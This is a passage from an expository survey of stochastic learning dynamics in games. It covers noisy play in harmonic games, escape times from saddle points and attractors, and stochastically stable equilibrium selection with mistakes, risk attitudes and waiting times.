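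Theorem 4 of Cauvin and colleagues generalises this to all harmonic games. For each such game, they define a quantity that measures the distance from the mixed equilibrium and stays constant without noise, as E does in matching pennies. With noise, its average grows without bound, and the average time it takes to reach any given level is finite.

Play takes a finite time, on average, to leave any closed region that does not touch the boundary. Once it is far enough out, however, its average time to return to the region near the mixed equilibrium is infinite (Theorem 5). Similarly, a fair random walk on a line is certain to return to its starting point but takes infinitely long on average. Play therefore spends a vanishing fraction of its time in any region away from the boundary.

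The theorem does not determine whether play keeps returning to the interior or eventually approaches the boundary for good. Cauvin and colleagues show that both can happen, using games in which all payoffs are zero, so that the score differences follow Brownian motion. With two players and two strategies each, there are two score differences, and Brownian motion in two dimensions returns to every neighbourhood with probability 1, though the expected return time is infinite. With three players, still with two strategies each, there are three score differences, and Brownian motion in three dimensions eventually leaves every bounded region forever, so play converges to the boundary.

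In matching pennies with constant steps, play drifts outwards even without shocks to the payoffs. If the players draw their choices at random and learn what each strategy would have earned, each score difference moves up or down by exactly the step size γ each round. For small γ, E therefore rises on average at a rate of about γ(x(1 − x) + y(1 − y))/2 per unit of time, the same as if shocks gave each score difference a variance of γ. The random choices account for 4γ × x(1 − x)y(1 − y) of this. The rest arises because each step is straight while the loops are curved, and it makes up almost all of the rise near the corners.

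Imitation is more extreme. Engel and Piliouras have studied random replicator dynamics in zero-sum games, and Cauvin and colleagues cite their work for the finding that play typically converges to the boundary even if the shocks are weak. We can verify this for matching pennies. In the imitation version, player 1's part of E rises at an average rate of

σ²(1/4 − x(1 − x)/2),

which is at least σ²/8, and the same holds for player 2. So E rises at a rate of at least σ²/4 everywhere, including near the corners, and over time this outgrows the noise. Play converges to the boundary with probability 1 for any σ above zero.

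Cauvin and colleagues contrast their model with a model of shocks to populations in the same way. The contrast does not hold when all shocks are equally strong, because the two models then have the same equation. When the shocks are unequal, whether it holds depends on how much they differ. In matching pennies, small differences only move the point around which play circles.

*On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations* (Bravo and Mertikopoulos, 2014) studies a decreasing learning rate, where players multiply their cumulative scores by a factor that shrinks over time. In two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, the time average of play then converges to equilibrium, however strong the noise is. A factor proportional to 1/√t gives the fastest guaranteed reduction in regret. Noise in the cumulative scores grows like √t, so this factor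 keeps the noise's effect on players' choices roughly constant. The choices therefore keep fluctuating while their average settles.

Cauvin and colleagues conjecture that the outward drift in harmonic games ends if the learning rate shrinks to zero, and that play then settles at a constant distance from the mixed equilibrium. This happens in matching pennies with steps of 1/n.

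## How long does escape take, and where is the state found in the long run?

Constant noise drives the state away from saddle points and eventually away from most attractors too. When the noise is weak, the time to leave a saddle point grows with the logarithm of 1/σ, where σ is the strength of the noise, while the time to leave an attractor grows exponentially in 1/σ². In the long run, the process therefore spends almost none of its time near unstable states, however often it passes through them.

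### Leaving a saddle point

Near a resting point with a positive eigenvalue λ, the displacement x in the unstable direction follows

dx = λx dt + σ dW.

Suppose x starts at 0. A shock at time s has grown by the factor exp(λ(t − s)) at time t, so exp(−λt) × x(t) is a sum of shocks with weights exp(−λs). The variance of this sum tends to σ²/(2λ). After a while, therefore,

x(t) ≈ σ/√(2λ) × Z × exp(λt),

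where Z is a standard normal random number. Solving for the time at which x reaches a distance d gives

t ≈ (1/λ) × (ln(1/σ) + ln(d√(2λ)) − ln|Z|).

Only the first term depends on the strength of the noise. For λ = 1/2 and σ = 0.001 it equals 2 ln 1000, or about 13.8 units of time. |Z| is typically 0.67, which adds 0.8 units if d = 1. Making the noise ten times weaker adds 4.6 units.

Escape takes slightly longer in the matching game because its mean motion slows away from the centre. With independent shocks of strength 0.001 to both players' score differences, the median time for the probabilities of A to move from the centre to 0.95 or 0.05 is about 18 units. For exponential weights with a constant step size γ and random choices, the shock strength σ is √γ near the centre, so a step of 0.01 gives escape within about 900 rounds.

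Yuri Kifer proved in 1981 that the exit time divided by ln(1/σ) tends to 1/λ as σ → 0, where λ is the largest eigenvalue, and that the state leaves along the most unstable direction when there are several unstable ones. Bakhtin (2018), in *Exit asymptotics for small diffusion about an unstable equilibrium*, added the random term −ln|Z|/λ to the exit time and proved that the state leaves on each side with probability 1/2. His theorem covers every start on the stable manifold, and the choice of start changes only the constant in the exit time. In the matching game, escape takes about 0.55 time units longer from (0.9, 0.1) than from the centre.

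A process that leaves one saddle point may reach another. Bakhtin (2007), in *Noisy heteroclinic networks*, studied systems in which paths of the mean dynamic connect several saddle points. If time is measured in units of ln(1/σ), then as σ goes to zero the process spends all its time at saddle points and jumps between them instantly. Almada Monter and Bakhtin (2010), in *Normal forms approach to diffusion near hyperbolic equilibria*, show that the place where the process leaves one saddle point determines where it enters the neighbourhood of the next, and can affect its route after that. These results assume noise in every direction, so they do not carry over directly to the corners of the simplex under random choices.

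### Leaving an attractor

To leave an attractor, the noise has to work against the mean motion for some time. Freidlin and Wentzell developed the theory of such rare events around 1970. Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, derives its main formula from the normal distribution. If the mean motion is m(x), the noise must supply the difference between the actual speed x' and m(x). The probability that the process follows a given path is then roughly

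exp(−cost/σ²), where cost = ½ × the integral of (x' − m(x))² over time.

In one dimension, the most likely escape path minimizes the action, which is half the integral of (x' − m)² over time. We can find this path by writing (x' − m)² as (x' + m)² − 4x'm. The first term vanishes if x' = −m, so the state moves away from the attractor as fast as it would otherwise return. The second term gives an action of 2A, where A is the area between the curve m(x) and the axis, from the attractor to the edge of its basin. The average escape time therefore grows like exp(2A/σ²).

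For a concrete case, take a learner who plays the matching game against a copy that shares its scores. A match pays 2, and scores fade at rate 1/2, as in the rule of Abdelraouf and colleagues. Without noise, the score difference U changes at rate

m(U) = 2(2x − 1) − U/2.

There are three resting points. The one at x = 0.5 repels, with λ = 1/2, and the ones at x ≈ 0.021 and x ≈ 0.979 attract, each with A ≈ 1.306. Hendrik Kramers's 1940 formula gives a factor of about 14 in front of the exponential.

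| Noise σ | Leaving x = 0.5: 2 ln(1/σ) | Getting from x = 0.979 to x = 0.021 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | about 500,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | about 4 × 10¹¹⁴ |
| 0.001 | 13.8 | about 10 to the power 1.1 million |

In several dimensions, the most likely escape path need not be the reverse of the path back, because the mean motion may circulate instead of simply descending a potential. Freidlin and Wentzell define the quasi-potential of a state as the smallest action, a measure of how unlikely a path is, needed to reach it from the attractor. *Path integral derivation and numerical computation of large deviation prefactors* (2021) restates their theorem that, as σ tends to zero, σ² times the logarithm of the average exit time tends to the smallest quasi-potential on the boundary of the region. The theorem gives only the exponent, so it is reliable for comparing very long exit times but not for predicting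 when escape will happen.

The eigenvalues at the attractors, which determine how fast small disturbances die out, do not determine where the process spends more time. In Yan's simulation of a resource and its consumers, disturbances die out about twice as fast at one of the two stable states, yet the process spends only 36% of its time near that state and 64% near the other. The simulation uses fairly strong noise because transitions would be too rare to observe with weaker noise.

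### Large finite populations

Random choices in a finite population produce noise of the same kind. If N people revise their strategies one at a time, each revision changes a strategy's share by 1/N, and N revisions take one unit of time. The variance per unit of time is therefore of order 1/N, so a population of a million has a σ of roughly 0.001. A population of size N leaves an interior saddle point after a time of about (ln N)/(2λ), while the time to leave an attractor grows exponentially with N.

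Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, study finite populations that repeatedly play a finite game. They bound how long the population stays near an attractor of the deterministic equation and how often it visits one. In the working paper, Benaïm and Weibull (2000) show that if the deterministic path from the current state enters the basin of an attractor, the population reaches any given neighbourhood of that attractor within a fixed time, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially as the population size N grows. It then stays there for a time that almost surely exceeds an exponential function of N.

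During this stay, the population spends almost all its time at the attractor's Birkhoff centre, which consists of the states that deterministic paths keep returning to and the limits of such states. If the attractor contains a saddle point and the paths that lead from it to stable points, the centre includes the saddle point but not the connecting paths. This result therefore does not rule out finding the population at the saddle point in the long run, but the escape times do, because noise drives the population away in logarithmic time.

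### Which conventions survive as mistakes become rare

Given enough time, a population that keeps making mistakes visits every attractor. Dean Foster and Peyton Young asked in 1990 where such a process spends its time as the noise tends to zero. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Young (1993) answered this for populations in which people usually play best replies but occasionally make mistakes. They looked for the stochastically stable states, whose long-run probability stays positive as the mistake rate ε goes to zero.

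Suppose ten people play a coordination game. Two people who meet earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. In each step, one person drawn at random reconsiders, picking the better strategy against the current shares in the whole population with probability 1 − ε and the worse one with probability ε. If n people use A, then A earns 2n/10 on average and B earns (10 − n)/10, so A is better when n is at least 4.

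If everybody uses B, four people have to choose A by mistake before A becomes the better strategy. If everybody uses A, seven people have to choose B by mistake. Leaving the B convention therefore has a probability of order ε⁴ and leaving the A convention one of order ε⁷. The long-run probability of B relative to A shrinks like ε³. Because n changes by at most one per step, we can calculate the long-run probabilities exactly:

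| Mistake rate ε | All use A | All use B | Three or four use A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

At the mixed equilibrium, 1/3 of the population uses A, which falls between three and four users. The probability of these two states vanishes much faster than that of the B convention, because the population leaves them without any further mistakes. In general, as ε tends to zero, the long-run distribution approaches one that the mistake-free process leaves unchanged. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, recall that every such distribution gives probability zero to states that the mistake-free process eventually leaves for good.

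The method selects the risk-dominant convention, which has the higher payoff in this game but need not in others. In a symmetric game with two strategies, the risk-dominant convention is the one where a person loses more by deviating alone. Its strategy is also the better choice against an opponent who picks each strategy with probability 1/2. Garrido-Merchán's hunters end up hunting hare because they lose 2 by deviating alone from the hare equilibrium but only 1 from the stag equilibrium. In a group of ten such hunters, four mistakes are enough to leave the stag equilibrium, but leaving the hare equilibrium takes seven.

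Learners whose steps shrink over time do not select among attractors in this way, because their noise fades too quickly to keep moving them between attractors. According to *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* (2024), they would need additional noise that fades much more slowly than the step sizes.

### When a mixture is selected

A mixed state keeps its long-run weight if the mistake-free process returns to it. This happens in one-population games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy, such as the hawk–dove game. Suppose ten people play it with the same rule as before. Hawk is the better strategy if there are fewer than five hawks, and dove is better if there are more. If there are exactly five, the person picks at random. Without mistakes, the number of hawks therefore moves towards five and then fluctuates between four and six. As ε tends to zero, the population has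 five hawks 55% of the time and four or six hawks 45% of the time. The population is mixed, although each person uses a pure strategy at any given moment.

If two separate populations of ten play hawk–dove against each other, the even mixture is a saddle point and its long-run probability falls to zero. With five hawks in each population, both strategies give the same payoff, so players choose between them at random. These random choices soon tip the populations towards opposite strategies, even if no one makes a mistake.

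### How the selection depends on the noise

The prediction that mistakes select the risk-dominant convention assumes that people are about equally likely to err in every state. Bergin and Lipman consider a game in which both players earn 8 at one equilibrium and 6 at the other, which is risk-dominant. Players who earn 8, the highest payoff in the game, have little reason to experiment. If the mistake rate is ε near the equilibrium with 6 but only ε to the power α near the equilibrium with 8, then in large populations mistakes select the equilibrium with 8 instead when α is above 3/2. Leaving the equilibrium with 8 still takes fewer mistakes, but each one is much less likely.

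Bergin and Lipman prove that, for almost any model of how mistakes affect behaviour, any long-run distribution of the mistake-free process can be selected by letting mistake rates shrink at different speeds in different states. Multiplying the rates by fixed constants is not enough. Their result weakens every prediction about which of several strict equilibria will prevail. The saddle point still cannot be selected, because every distribution in the theorem gives it probability zero.

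Which equilibrium is selected also changes if the noise affects payoffs instead of choices. *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (Cabrales, 2000) combines population shocks with a small inflow of newcomers who choose at random. In one version of the paper's example, people in a group choose high or low effort. Low effort always earns 2. High effort earns 4 if everybody else in the group also chooses it and 1 otherwise. In pairs, high effort is better if more than 1/3 of the population chooses it. This threshold is 0.58 in groups of three and rises further in larger groups. Mistake counting therefore selects high effort in pairs and low effort in groups of three or more.

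Under payoff shocks, high effort prevails in groups of every size. The difficult part of a transition is getting the first few people to change, because imitation is slow when there are few people to imitate. The outcome therefore depends on the payoff gaps at the two equilibria. A person who deviates alone loses 2 when everyone else chooses high effort, but only 1 when everyone else chooses low effort. With only two players per group, the two methods agree.

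A large basin of attraction can be easy to leave when its equilibria form a continuum. Cabrales recounts an example that Young and Foster published in 1991. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, people always cooperate, always defect, or play tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. Mixtures of cooperators and tit-for-tat players are at rest until there are so many cooperators that defectors would do better. Mistakes made one at a time can move the population through these mixtures until one more lets defectors spread. Leaving the state where everybody defects takes several mistakes at once. As mistakes become rare, the population therefore spends almost all its time defecting, although the cooperative states have the larger basin.

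The answer may also depend on which limit is taken first, small noise or large population. Mistake counting takes the small-noise limit first, and *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2015) lays the groundwork for taking the large-population limit first. *Selection problems in Large Deviations in Games under the logit choice protocol* (2020) reports that the order makes no difference in games with two strategies and describes the general case as a major open question.

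### Attitudes to risk

Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, keep the mistakes uniform and change how people evaluate payoffs. A person with risk parameter β values a random payoff R at

(1/β) × ln(average of exp(βR)).

The person is risk-seeking if β is positive and risk-averse if it is negative. As β tends to zero, the value approaches the ordinary average. An even chance of 0 or 4 is worth 2.87 for β = 0.5 and 1.13 for β = −0.5.

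Their Theorem 3 compares the costs of escaping from the two equilibria, which under uniform mistakes are simply the numbers of mistakes. The equilibrium that costs more to leave has all the long-run weight in the limit. In one of their games, two players earn 4 each if both choose strategy 1 and 3 each if both choose strategy 2. After a mismatch, the player of strategy 1 earns 0 and the player of strategy 2 earns 2. For a population of 100, the formula gives the following counts:

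| Risk parameter β | Mistakes needed to leave strategy 1 | Mistakes needed to leave strategy 2 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 24 | 77 | strategy 2 |
| 0 | 40 | 60 | strategy 2 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 43 | strategy 1 |

In large populations, the switch occurs at β ≈ 0.28, or at β ≈ 0.42 under logit choice, where people are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more payoff. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists whenever one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other has the better worst case. More risk-seeking populations then select the equilibrium with the higher payoff, and more risk-averse populations select the one with the better worst case. If one equilibrium is at least as good in both respects and strictly better in one, it is selected whatever the attitude to risk. The convention with payoff 2 in the population of ten is an example.

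The analysis extends to two populations with different attitudes to risk but leaves the general case under logit choice open. In the symmetric games, attitudes to risk move the mixed state that separates the two basins of attraction, but that state remains unstable and receives no weight in the long run.

### Waiting times and the relevant horizon

The main reply to all these selection results is that the long run may never arrive. In the population of ten with payoffs 2 and 1, suppose that each person reconsiders about once a day. We can calculate how long a population that starts with everybody using B takes, on average, until four people use A:

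| Mistake rate ε | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34 days |
| 0.01 | 358 years |
| 0.001 | 3.3 million years |

As mistakes become rarer, the selection becomes sharper but the wait becomes longer. With ε = 0.01, the A convention has almost all the long-run weight, but a population that starts with B will probably still use it centuries later. In the example of Mohammadi and colleagues with β = 0.5, leaving the worse equilibrium requires 43 mistakes among 100 people before the others correct them, which practically never happens when the rate of mistakes is small. Over realistic time spans, the starting point and early chance events determine which attractor a large population occupies.

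The conclusion about unstable states does not suffer from this problem, because escaping from them takes only logarithmic time.

Selection between conventions can also be fast if a transition can proceed in small steps. Suppose the ten people stand in a circle and play only with their two neighbours. Anyone with at least one neighbour who uses A then does better with A. If one person in a circle of B users tries A by mistake, there is a two-in-three chance that a neighbour reconsiders before this person does and switches to A as well. Each of the two then does better by keeping A, and A can spread round the circle without further mistakes. With ε = 0.01, A takes about two weeks on average to gain this foothold, compared with 358 years when everyone interacts with everyone else.
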